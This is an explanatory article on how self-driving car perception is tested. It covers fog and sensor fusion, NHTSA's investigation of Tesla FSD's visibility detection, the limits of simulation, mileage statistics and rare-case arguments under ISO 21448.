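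The 2021 method assumes that fog has the same density everywhere, but real fog often lies in banks. If 30 metres of clear air are followed by 20 metres of dense fog with a at 0.06, an object at the far side, 50 metres away, returns exp(−2.4), or 9%, of its clear-air signal. Uniform fog with 125 metres of visibility would weaken that return by the same amount, but it would produce phantom points close to the car, whereas the bank would produce them about 30 metres ahead, where they could resemble the back of a truck.

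Recordings made in real bad weather include these banks, along with dirty lenses, spray and changes in how people drive, but such recordings make it harder to tell what caused a drop in accuracy. A collection of snowy drives may come from different streets, with fewer cyclists and more parked cars than the clear drives, and these differences would change a detector's score even without the snow. People also label objects less reliably when they can barely see them. Recording in a fog chamber, a hall that machines fill with fog of known density, avoids some of these problems but allows only simple scenes at short distances.

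Tests in simulated and real weather should agree best on how much range lidar loses in steady fog, because that loss depends mostly on physics. They are less likely to agree on spray, wet roads or snow-covered lanes, because software that adds weather to a clear recording doesn't change the original road or traffic. A detector's measured loss in added fog is therefore more useful for comparing versions of that detector than for predicting how often a car will fail in a real winter. The same caution applies to searches for failures in simulated weather. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022), for example, looked for likely sequences of lidar disturbances that disrupt tracking and prediction.

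### When combining sensors helps

Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. At night, a lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera misses. In fog, both lose range together because they depend on light of similar wavelengths. Adding radar helps much more in fog than adding cameras, which helps little. Extra cameras can help with glare, though, if they don't all face the sun.

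Weather that affects two sensors at once can make them fail together far more often than independent errors would. Suppose a camera and a radar each independently miss one vehicle in 100, so both miss the same vehicle once in 10,000. Now suppose wet snow covers both sensors on 1% of drives, and each then independently misses half of all vehicles. Those drives add 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 joint misses per 10,000 vehicles. Snow then accounts for nearly all the joint misses, and tests in good weather would not reveal this risk.

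Radar also gives much less detail than a camera. It may detect something stationary ahead without showing whether it is a stopped car, a metal plate in the road or an overhead sign. Some older driver-assistance systems ignored many radar returns from stationary objects for this reason. If fog keeps the camera from identifying the object, the planner has to either brake for what may be only a sign or keep going and risk hitting a stopped car.

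The software also has to determine how much to rely on each sensor. A network trained mostly in clear weather may have learned that lidar points nearly always mean a solid object, so it could treat phantom points as an obstacle even when the camera shows an empty road. Giving the lidar less weight in fog solves this only if the system detects the fog. A car with one type of sensor needs fog detection even more, since its only safe options are to slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

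### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating the degradation detection system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla introduced the detection system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility, including a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes identified by the time the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, which had caused one death and one injury.

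NHTSA attributes the crashes it reviewed to FSD failing to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, failing to warn about them until immediately before impact, or both. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust. NHTSA found further crashes of this type in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

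In those further crashes, the system failed to detect the vehicle and also failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. When driver assistance loses track of a vehicle in fog, the driver may still be able to avoid a crash by taking over, but only if they know they need to. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known. A driver who can see the car ahead through the glare has no obvious reason to suspect that the cameras are impaired.

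Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated systems.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates its camera system's problem with glare. Finer readings from each pixel could plausibly preserve detail near a bright light. Fog is a different problem because much of the light that reaches the camera comes from the fog itself. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use the feature.

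The nine crashes don't give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would give only a rate across all conditions unless Tesla can also separate out the miles driven in fog, dust or glare.

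On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of its investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It also listed six more recent incidents that may be related. Its July letter to Tesla included 24 questions, one of them about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, but the letter doesn't describe its contents.

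In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The agency quotes public statements that could lead drivers to expect too much, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

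The letter also asks how many fog, glare and dust images Tesla used to train two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", and how often each version was right or wrong. These questions imply that the software that checks for poor visibility is itself a trained model. If so, it can fail on an unfamiliar kind of glare or dust, just as an object detector can fail on an unfamiliar vehicle.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full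 self-driving’ mode*.

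## What does a closed-world simulation leave out?

Software that adds fog to a recording changes one condition in an existing scene. In a full simulated test, engineers build the whole scene. They make choices at several steps and can leave out a rare case at any of them.

### How engineers build a simulated test

According to *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), experts in the industry usually start by writing a set of scenarios, each with at most one or two "actors of interest", meaning road users that interact with the car's planned path. In one scenario, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van.

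Each entry has parameters, and engineers give each one a range. For example, the car might travel at 20 to 40 mph, the pedestrian walk at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and the van stand 10 to 50 metres ahead.

The simulator then fills the scene from a library of three-dimensional models of objects such as vans, people, trees and buildings. A renderer uses a mathematical model of each camera and lidar to compute what that sensor would record. The driving software receives these data as if they came from real sensors, and its steering and braking commands move the simulated car.

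A rule then determines whether the run passes. It may check for collisions, broken traffic laws or harsh braking. It can also check perception by comparing the objects the software detected with the simulator's complete record of the objects it placed. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, this way in LGSVL, a simulator built on a game engine. Producing such a record for real images takes a lot of work. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, cite a driving benchmark whose detailed labels took people more than 90 minutes per image.

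### Four kinds of simulated test

The tests that need the least computation skip the renderer and give the planner a perfect list of objects and their types, positions and speeds. They suit questions about planning, such as whether the car leaves enough room when it merges. They cannot reveal perception errors because the perception system never runs. Wang and colleagues pointed out this gap in most earlier research on finding dangerous scenarios automatically.

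Uber's crash in Tempe shows how much such a test can miss. A perfect object list would have contained one pedestrian with a stable label and a full history of her movement. The software would probably have predicted her path across the road and passed the test.

Game-engine simulators such as LGSVL and CARLA render the sensor data, so they can test the whole system. But their scenes contain only what someone has modelled.

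Replay, the open-loop kind of simulation, uses recordings of real drives. Because the sensor data are real, replay is a good way to check whether a new detector still misses an object that an old one missed. But if the new software brakes earlier or changes lane, the recorded images no longer match the car's position.

Reconstruction is meant to remove that limit. Software fits a three-dimensional model to a recorded scene and renders it from new positions. Gaussian splatting, a common method, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background, so an engineer can edit a single vehicle. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive inside CARLA and uses splatting for the camera view. In its one urban test drive, a driving model's behaviour was closer to its real-road behaviour with the splatted view than with CARLA's ordinary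 graphics. The chip company NVIDIA describes reconstruction as confined to a "fixed reconstruction envelope", because the recording holds little information about views far from the original route.

| Kind of test | What perception receives | Can the scene react to the car? | Where the objects come from | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect object list | Nothing | Yes | The catalogue | Any perception error |
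| Game engine | Rendered sensor data | Yes | A library of models | Objects nobody modelled |
| Replay | Recorded sensor data | No | Whatever the fleet met | What follows if the car acts differently |
| Reconstruction | Data rendered from a recorded scene | Yes, close to the recorded route | Recorded scenes, with edits | Reliable views far from that route |

### What drops out at each step

Simulation libraries leave out objects, including ordinary ones. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) used digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies, of two real intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles. Neither twin had any walking pedestrians, and both lacked bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs and parked bikes. On real scans from Los Angeles, a detector trained on simulated data placed two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes on such clutter. Testing in the twin could not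 have exposed these mistakes, because the twin contained none of the objects that the detector mistook for people.

A data set's labels can limit a test in the same way. Woodlief and colleagues make test images by adding labelled objects to real street images. They would like to add crashed cars, which may be harder to recognise because their shape has changed. But the street images have no label for crashed cars, so their program cannot find one to add.

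Some cases are missing even though the library holds every object in them, because the catalogue's format can't represent how those objects relate. For example, a format that gives each vehicle its own path and points it along that path can represent a tow truck and a pickup, but not the pickup being towed backwards at an angle. Adding more vehicle models would not help. Similarly, a format that treats an officer as an ordinary pedestrian can't represent the officer's hand signals overruling a green light.

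Sampling each parameter independently from its range causes a less obvious problem. Suppose it rains on 10% of real drives, the road is wet on 15%, and people with umbrellas appear on 5%, always in the rain. In 10,000 real drives, rain, a wet road and umbrellas occur together 500 times. If a program draws the three independently at the same rates, they occur together in only 7 or 8 of 10,000 runs, while about 450 runs have umbrellas under a dry sky. Each parameter has the correct frequency, but the test rarely includes a common situation in which reflections from the wet road and umbrellas hiding people's heads make detection harder.

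Sensor models leave out physical effects. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulation of a commercial lidar that counts single photons. A very strong return can bounce inside such a sensor and create ghost points, and a burst of early photons can distort the measured distance. Modelling these effects and the shape of the laser pulse reduced the simulation's typical distance error by about 1.5 metres.

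Simulated weather can have the right intensity and still affect perception differently from real weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that engineers should judge artificial rain partly by whether it degrades recognition the way real rain does, because matching the nominal rainfall rate doesn't guarantee the same effect.

The software tested in simulation may also differ from the software in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an engineer who said that a model can behave differently once developers convert and compress it for a vehicle's computer. A simulation that runs the original version misses any error that the conversion introduces.

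The pass rule is the hardest part to repair, because whoever writes it has to know the right behaviour in advance. None of Waymo's 13 entries into closed freeway areas in spring 2026 caused a collision, so a rule that checks only for collisions would have passed all of them. An engineer who has never heard of a rolling roadblock won't write a rule against overtaking one. Without that rule, a simulator could by chance generate a rolling roadblock, with a police car weaving across the lanes, and record overtaking it as a success.

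### Building the truck that carries traffic lights

Suppose an engineer wants to recreate the truck carrying deactivated traffic lights in a simulator like LGSVL. Pham and colleagues define a driving scenario as a map, which includes the roads and traffic lights, plus information about the test car and other road users. The engineer can easily write a catalogue entry in which the car follows 30 metres behind a truck on a highway at 60 mph, and can easily set ranges for the speed and distance. The library also has a truck.

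The attempt fails when the engineer tries to load the truck. In this format, a traffic light is part of the map, with a fixed position and a state such as red or green, so a vehicle can't carry it.

The engineer could instead place a row of lights beside the highway, but that would test a different situation. At 60 mph, the car would pass a light 30 metres ahead in just over a second. The lights on the real truck stayed ahead of the car because they were moving with it.

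A script could move one of the map's traffic lights along with the truck. The image would be roughly right, but the simulator would wrongly label the cargo as a working traffic light, so if the car reported one, a perception check would count it as correct. If the light happened to be red, a traffic-law check could fail the car for not stopping. The real lights were switched off, and the simulator may not offer that state.

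To make this work, the engineer has to build a new model in which the lights are part of the truck's body, and add a rule that the car should keep moving with traffic and not brake for the cargo. Neither is especially difficult, but nobody would do either without first imagining the scene or hearing about it from a driver who had seen it.

Even then, the result depends on the renderer. Sunlight on a dark lens might make a switched-off light look lit. If the simulated lens doesn't reflect the sun in the same way, the car could pass the test and still misread the real truck. Some set-ups would avoid the problem entirely. Wang and colleagues list the state of the traffic lights, along with lidar data and maps, among the inputs to the driving systems they test. If the simulator supplies that state directly, the software doesn't need to find traffic lights in an image, so the cargo can't mislead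 it.

### How differently does perception behave on simulated data?

A simulated scene with the right objects is useful only if the car perceives it much as it would perceive the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this sim-to-real gap. The gap can hide failures when the simulator is easier than reality, which creates false confidence. It can also cause false alarms when the simulator introduces its own flaws, and engineers then waste time on problems that no real car would have.

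The most direct way to measure what a simulation leaves out is to run the same detector on real and simulated images of the same moments. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, did this for 111 reconstructed scenes from nuScenes, using detectors trained only on real images. Accuracy below is mean average precision out of 100. The last column, also out of 100, measures how closely a detector's output on the rendered images matched its output on the real ones.

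| Detector | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on rendered images | Agreement between the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer were almost equally accurate on real images, but on rendered images PETR lost nearly half its score and BEVFormer about a quarter. A simulator that is good enough for one detector may therefore be useless for another, so a developer has to measure the drop in accuracy from real to rendered images again for each new model.

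The gap also widened when the simulated car left its recorded route. Lindström and colleagues first fine-tuned BEVFormer on images with typical rendering flaws, which narrowed the gap. They then moved the virtual car two metres sideways, and agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5. No real photographs exist from those positions, so part of the drop may come from a harder view. Still, a car that swerves around an obstacle will often end up two metres from the recorded path. The scenes also exclude night and heavy rain, the conditions most likely to cause trouble, because no neural renderer for driving could reproduce lens flare and spray at the time.

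Newer renderers come closer to matching real images. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested the driving model UniAD on real images and on versions of them rendered by four simulators. The average error of its planned path was 0.76 metres on the real images, 0.82 metres with the paper's own simulator, and between 0.94 and 1.15 metres with the other three. The shortest time to a collision fell from 3.5 seconds on real images to 3.3 seconds with the best simulator and 2.4 with the worst, so the rendered images made the model's driving look more dangerous than it was. By contrast, in an earlier test on 14 sequences, *NeuroNCAP* (2024) found that UniAD and another model had similar or lower collision rates on rendered images than on real ones. UniAD detected objects almost equally well on both.

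If a planner relies mostly on the car's past motion, its path won't change much when the images do, so a small difference in path error is weaker evidence about perception than it seems.

Other experiments train a detector on simulated data and test it on real data. This doesn't test whether a simulated test is valid, but it helps locate the differences between simulation and reality. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) compares real lidar scans of autonomous race cars on a Las Vegas track with simulated scans, made by replaying every car's GPS path in a virtual copy of the track. Detectors trained on the simulated scans scored about 14% lower on real scans than detectors trained on real ones. Both datasets had the same type of car in the same positions on the same track, so missing road users can't explain the gap. Adding simple noise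 to the simulated sensor reduced the gap.

Chen and Kuo found that cars in the Hannover twin were too small and had too few lidar points. The points on each car covered about 3.4 by 1.4 metres, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 metres for real cars, and real objects had about twice as many points at the same distance. Correcting the size and density raised the average precision for cars from about 0.56 to 0.63 out of 1. With enough care, simulated data can come close to real data for familiar objects. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on images generated from a digital twin reached 93% of the score of one trained on real images from the same area.

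Some of the gap isn't specific to simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that a detector trained on its simulated data performs much worse on real images, but notes that similar drops occur between real data sets recorded with different cars and sensors.

Measures of realism can be badly misleading. Chen and Kuo entered a competition that scored simulated lidar scans for their resemblance to real ones. They divided the space into small cells and put the right share of points into each. This raised their realism score for Hannover from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that two sets of real scans score against each other. Yet only about 29% of the points came from the digital twin, and the program had placed the rest at random inside their cells. The score measured roughly where the points were, not whether they formed recognisable objects.

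Agreement between a model's outputs on real and synthetic images can also mislead. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, examined which parts of an image a model relied on. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels that had changed. They then compared the maps for real street images with those for synthetic versions from ten image generators. Neither a close visual match nor matching outputs reliably predicted similar maps for any of the three models they tested. These maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, but the finding matters for natural adversarial examples because a detector might find pedestrians by their shape in the simulator and partly by the colour of their clothes on the road. It would do equally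 well in both when pedestrians wore ordinary colours, but could miss someone in a yellow raincoat on the road.

Physical experiments give some support to simulation. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, and a few runs with a real vehicle confirmed that perception got worse as the simulations predicted. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in simulation. Some failures occurred in only one setting, and differences in what the car perceived mattered more than differences in how it moved. Inserting virtual obstacles into the car's real camera and depth images matched reality most closely.

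It is still hard to say how often a perception gap changes a test's result. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review reported more than one of these kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image quality or detection can't establish whether the car would have crashed.

### Are self-driving cars really tested in closed-world simulations?

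Amos-Binks and colleagues assert that developers test cars in closed-world simulations, but they don't measure how much of the testing is done this way. Developers' own accounts describe a much broader programme. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) write that Waymo tests its whole system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Waymo (2022) reports that after simulation and closed-course tests, its cars drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco in a year, with trained specialists at the wheel who could take over. Waymo also used those miles to check how realistic its simulations were.

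Waymo also releases its service in stages. Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’* reports that the company planned to carry its own employees on driverless freeway trips in Phoenix before carrying the public. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it applies twelve acceptance criteria before major changes, such as safety-relevant software updates and expansion into new areas.

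Other companies do this too. Song and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described a progression from simulated models to real software, hardware and vehicles, and the companies' programmes also included replayed drives, proving grounds and public roads. Several thought a simulator could be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and materials are hard to reproduce. None knew of an established way to tell when a set of scenarios covers enough. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, and nobody checked the descriptions against company records. But the interviewees were fairly frank about the weaknesses of their methods, which makes their accounts more credible.

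The charge is therefore wrong about testing as a whole and holds mainly for situations that no one has met. A test track has real sensors and real weather, but it is still a closed world because staff choose the props and manoeuvres. A test in which a real car drives among simulated traffic is also a closed world. Recorded drives can contain things nobody would have put on a list, but only if the fleet has already come across them. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics in 2026 that traditional simulation models are "constrained by the on-road data they collect". That limit is real, though she had a reason to stress the limits of older methods because she was promoting the company's new world model, which generates scenes its fleet has never recorded.

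Public roads are the only open-world setting in these programmes. Putting a specialist at the wheel or starting with a small group of riders reduces the harm from a surprise, but the car still has to encounter it before anyone can learn from it. Waymo chose Phoenix for its first driverless freeway rides, and its cars still missed ramp closures there in 2026.

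## Can more miles or more tests cover the rare cases?

Public roads can supply situations that nobody thought to simulate, so one plan is to keep driving until no new ones appear. Just showing that a fleet rarely kills anyone takes hundreds of millions of miles. Meeting every kind of scene that might lead to a death could take far more, and may be impossible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability, p, of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures would be unlikely if p were large, so the run puts an upper limit on p. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p that gives such a run only a 5% chance:

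(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n per mile. After 3 million miles without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once per million miles. A single failure during the run raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

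*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. The table gives the miles for three goals, all at 95% confidence.

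| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A rate no higher than this, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals this one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

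The mileage in the middle row is so high because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

### How present mileage compares

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and says it adds more than 4 million a week. Other operators publish few mileage figures or none, and no national rule requires them to, according to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers.

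Waymo has driven enough miles to meet the first goal for deaths only if nobody died, and the company doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. But it reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars had about three. The upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is therefore 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three killed anyone, and 2.9 if all three did.

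The billions of miles in the table assume a car only 20% better than people. Suppose instead that Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths, in line with the company's figure for injury crashes. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average and Waymo's cars 1.3. Two deaths or fewer would be enough to show at 95% confidence that the cars' rate was lower, and there would be an 87% chance of a count that low. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach 578 million miles in late 2027. Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer couldn't establish whether its cars cause fewer deaths before releasing them, but a large fleet may drive enough miles to do so after release.

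All of these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging car on unchanging roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier miles. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, which lets companies choose a flattering baseline. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. That is reasonable if updates mostly improve the car, but a bad update could take a long time to show up in the total. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its cities get little or no snow.

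The rule of three also applies to simulated tests, where even a huge number of miles can mislead. If Waymo's cars had driven 20 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit would be 0.015 per 100 million miles, about 70 times lower than the human rate. That limit would hold only for miles drawn from the same simulated world, so it wouldn't cover trucks carrying traffic lights if that world had none. Testing chosen high-risk scenarios takes fewer miles, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write that there is still no settled way to decide when to stop testing or to estimate the remaining risk.

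### What a heavy tail does

A low crash rate doesn't mean a fleet has met most of the situations that could cause a crash. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare case, and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. The car would then meet a rare case of some kind once every 10,000 miles on average.

After 100 million miles, the chance that the fleet has missed a particular kind is e⁻¹, or about 37%. About 3,679 kinds are therefore still unseen, and one of them turns up about every 27,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would at first encounter an unseen kind about 147 times a week.

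With a light tail, new kinds of rare cases soon stop appearing. Suppose there are only 100 kinds, and a car meets each once per million miles. The car again meets a rare case about every 10,000 miles, so over a short period a light tail looks the same as a heavy one.

| Miles driven | Heavy tail: kinds unseen, of 10,000 | Heavy tail: miles between unseen kinds | Light tail: kinds unseen, of 100 | Light tail: miles between unseen kinds |
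|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 9,900 | 10,100 | 37 | 27,000 |
| 10 million | 9,048 | 11,100 | Almost certainly 0 | Over 200 million |
| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 | 0 | None left |
| 1 billion | Probably 0 or 1 | Over 200 million | 0 | None left |

In this example, a billion miles is enough to exhaust even the heavy tail, but only because every kind is equally common. Suppose there are another 100,000 kinds that a car meets once per billion miles each. After 100 million miles, the fleet would meet an unseen kind every 7,900 miles. After a billion miles, it would have met nearly all of the original 10,000 kinds, but 37% of the rarer group would still be unseen, and it would meet one of those every 27,000 miles. Driving ten times as far would make encounters with unseen kinds only about three and a half times rarer.

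A developer can't count the kinds it has never met, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds met exactly once by the miles driven. In the first example, the fleet would have met about 3,679 kinds exactly once in 100 million miles, which gives the correct rate of one unseen kind every 27,000 miles. But it is hard to decide what counts as one kind. A developer that counted every freeway closure as the same kind would have few kinds met only once, and would get a reassuringly low estimate.

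### Koopman's argument and the curse of rarity

Koopman made the heavy-tail argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He applied it to "drive/fail/fix" development, in which engineers drive a car until something goes wrong, fix the problem and drive on. If surprises have a heavy tail, this cycle might never make the car acceptably safe. In the example with 10,000 kinds of surprise, fixing one kind removes only one in 10,000 encounters. Koopman concluded that cars must cope with novelty and detect when they encounter something unexpected.

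Koopman's 2026 essay compares rare crashes to lottery prizes. A million Powerball tickets probably include no grand prize winner, although the grand prize is in some sense the most important fact about the lottery. Koopman gives two more reasons why retraining can't catch everything. First, good driving depends on local knowledge, such as which streets fill with children on Halloween, so the number of combinations is practically infinite. Second, retraining on a known problem can fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad driving behavior harder to correct, but presents this as speculation.

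Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough of the rare cases, rather than all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. A weakness in his argument is that he doesn't measure the tail of rare cases. In related work, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that unusual behaviour by both human-driven and automated vehicles fits a power law, in which extreme deviations are much more common than under a bell curve. But this describes how far vehicles depart from normal driving, not how many kinds of strange object or scene a camera might encounter.

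*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that learning is hard because safety-critical events are so rare that ordinary data bury the useful information. On this view, the shape of the tail isn't essential, since learning is hard even if there are few kinds of event and the developer knows them all.

Training adjusts each weight in a network by the average of the changes that individual examples suggest. Let Y be the change suggested by one example, μ its average over all examples, and ρ the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that the changes from ordinary examples average out to zero, so that μ comes entirely from the critical ones. A developer could average all the examples as they are, or first set the ordinary ones to zero. Both methods give μ on average, but with different amounts of noise per example:

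- Using all examples, the variance is E[Y²] − μ².
- Keeping only the critical ones, it is ρE[Y²] − μ².

The second expression also assumes that Y² is as large, on average, for critical examples as for ordinary ones. The first variance is then at least 1/ρ times the second. If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger.

Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/ρ, so an event that is ten times rarer multiplies the ratio by only ten. They also acknowledge that the assumption about Y² fits best at the start of training. More practically, they point out that driving perception data can contain more than a million ordinary examples for every critical one, while the usual methods for unbalanced data handle up to about a thousand. The problem also gets worse as cars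 improve, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

In the light-tailed example, a fleet would meet all 100 kinds within about 10 million miles, so Koopman's worry about unseen cases would disappear. Liu and Feng's would remain, because each kind would still be a tiny part of the data. Developers can reduce that problem by picking out the rare examples and training on them more often. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng recommend including near misses as well as crashes, so that the network also learns from successful avoidance. These methods don't help with a kind of scene that no one has recorded, so Koopman's argument is harder to answer with data.

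### Could larger models handle cases they have never met?

The heavy-tail calculation counts encounters with unseen kinds of rare case, which do no harm if the car handles them well. If an unseen kind appears every 27,000 miles and the car mishandles one in 100, it makes a mistake every 2.7 million miles. If it mishandles one in 10,000, it makes a mistake every 270 million miles. Optimists expect larger models and more data to keep lowering this fraction. If they are right, a fleet would never need to encounter most kinds of rare case.

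People show that this is possible. Liu and Feng point out that a person typically learns to drive in under 100 hours. A learner starts with years of general knowledge, and vision-language models may supply some of it. Liu and Feng list these models as one of three possible remedies but warn that the models can generate false information.

The best evidence comes from ImageNet-A, the test set of real photos that fooled a classifier. The best large models now match people on it. A list of the photos' peculiarities would have been very long, but general improvements overcame most of them.

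This is good evidence that not every rare case needs its own fix. The evidence is weaker for cars, because the small, fast models that suit them still score far lower.

Waymo argues that its fleet regularly meets situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of them. This argument is convincing for hazards a fleet meets every week, but much weaker for those it has met once or never. The repeated entries into closed freeway lanes suggest that learning from one set of scenes doesn't always carry over to similar ones. Neither side has measured how often a car mishandles a kind of scene that is new to it. A developer could estimate this by withholding whole categories of scene from training and testing on them later.

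### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers already have a standard, ISO 21448, that treats unseen cases as a separate problem. Issued in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working detector misreads an unusual object. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, describe the standard as a response to the particular limits of AI in vehicles, including failures to detect, classify and track objects.

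The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles the scene safely, and the developer has evidence of this | The developer knows that the scene can cause dangerous behaviour |
| Unknown | Nobody has identified the scene, but the car would handle it safely | Nobody has identified the scene, and the car would behave dangerously |

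A scenario can move between these boxes. Until December 2023, a pickup towed backwards at an angle was apparently an unknown hazard for Waymo's cars. The two collisions made it a known hazard, and the software update was meant to make it harmless. The truck carrying traffic lights was probably unknown too, but it counts as non-hazardous because the Tesla never braked for the lights.

For known hazards, developers can change the design or restrict the system's use, then test the result. They can't write a test for a hazard nobody has identified. The standard therefore calls for them to search for such hazards, with methods such as long road tests and randomised scenarios, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. After release, they have to keep watching for hazards they missed.

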